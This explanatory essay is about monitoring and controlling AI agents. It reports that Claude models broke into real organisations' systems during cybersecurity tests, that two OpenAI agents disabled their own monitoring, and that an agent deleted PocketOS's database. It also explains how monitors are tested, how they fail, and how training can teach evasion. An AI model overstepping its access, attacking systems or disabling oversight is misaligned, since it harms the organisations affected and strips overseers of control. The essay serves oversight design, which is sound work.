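Anthropic's search of its own records shows how a check can fail without anyone noticing. Claude was supposed to have no internet access in some of the company's cybersecurity tests, but a setup mistake had connected it. Claude models broke into the systems of real organisations after being told that the exercise was a simulation. The evidence was already in Anthropic's records, but *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* explains that the company began its review only after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face.

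Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, but missed a set of transcripts in which Claude also had internet access. Staff noticed the gap while preparing records for METR, an outside evaluator, and found a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts. The first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts to Claude for review. This search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

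Spending two minutes on each of those 9.2 million transcripts would take one person more than 150 years of full-time work, so nobody could have repeated Claude's review by hand. But people could check the scope of the search, which was where the first search had gone wrong. Sharing records with outsiders helped even before they had read them.

The engineer could test a monitor by reading a random sample of the actions it passed, but this is a weak test for rare harms. If none of $n$ sampled actions is harmful, the true rate of harmful actions could still be as high as about $3/n$, at 95 percent confidence. After 300 harmless actions, the rate could still be as high as 1 percent, or up to 5,000 harmful actions among 500,000. Planting known violations and counting how many the monitor catches is more efficient. If it catches 83 out of 100, its catch rate for violations of that kind is probably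 between 74 and 89 percent. It may do worse on kinds that nobody thought to plant.

A second monitor helps only if it provides new information, as in Holmstrom's theorem. Another copy of the same model would add little because its errors would be correlated with the first copy's. A simple program that compares the number of records before and after each step may be more useful, even if it is less intelligent, because it fails for different reasons.

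Monitoring can also change the behaviour it measures. Ouchi warned that close surveillance makes employees less committed, so that they need even more of it. The problem with agents is different, because training that penalises whatever a monitor detects may teach a model to avoid detection. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that when the company added a classifier to some of its training environments, it modified the classifier to avoid rewarding evasion. Anthropic also extended offline monitoring to most other uses of its frontier agents inside the company.

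Each new checker also needs checking, but the chain can end with something simple enough for a person to verify, such as a short list of what each agent can access. Two of OpenAI's agents disabled their own monitoring in October, so the agents must not be able to change this list.

### What laws and companies require

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Checking only the end state would not achieve this. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, watch for anomalies, override or ignore its output, and stop it safely. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks and autonomy.

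The article does not require a person to approve every action, and a database migration would not normally count as high-risk. Under the article, the design should help overseers stay aware of automation bias, but there is no standard for how many errors they must catch. A company could provide every required control and still have an overseer who approves almost everything.

Microsoft's draft code of conduct for its own models puts human control ahead of finishing the task. THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) reports that a model must accept being shut down and must let a task fail rather than get around a rule. By that standard, an agent that leaves payroll on the old database because the accountants haven't finished has done the right thing. Microsoft was not yet using the draft in training when it published the document in September, but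 it plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

OpenAI's central system for stopping its agents can cut off a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, according to *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). That is fast enough to end an attack that goes on for days, like the one on Hugging Face, but the 35 seconds begin only when somebody gives the order. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database reportedly took nine seconds, so PocketOS would have had to block the command before it ran or keep the access key away from the agent.
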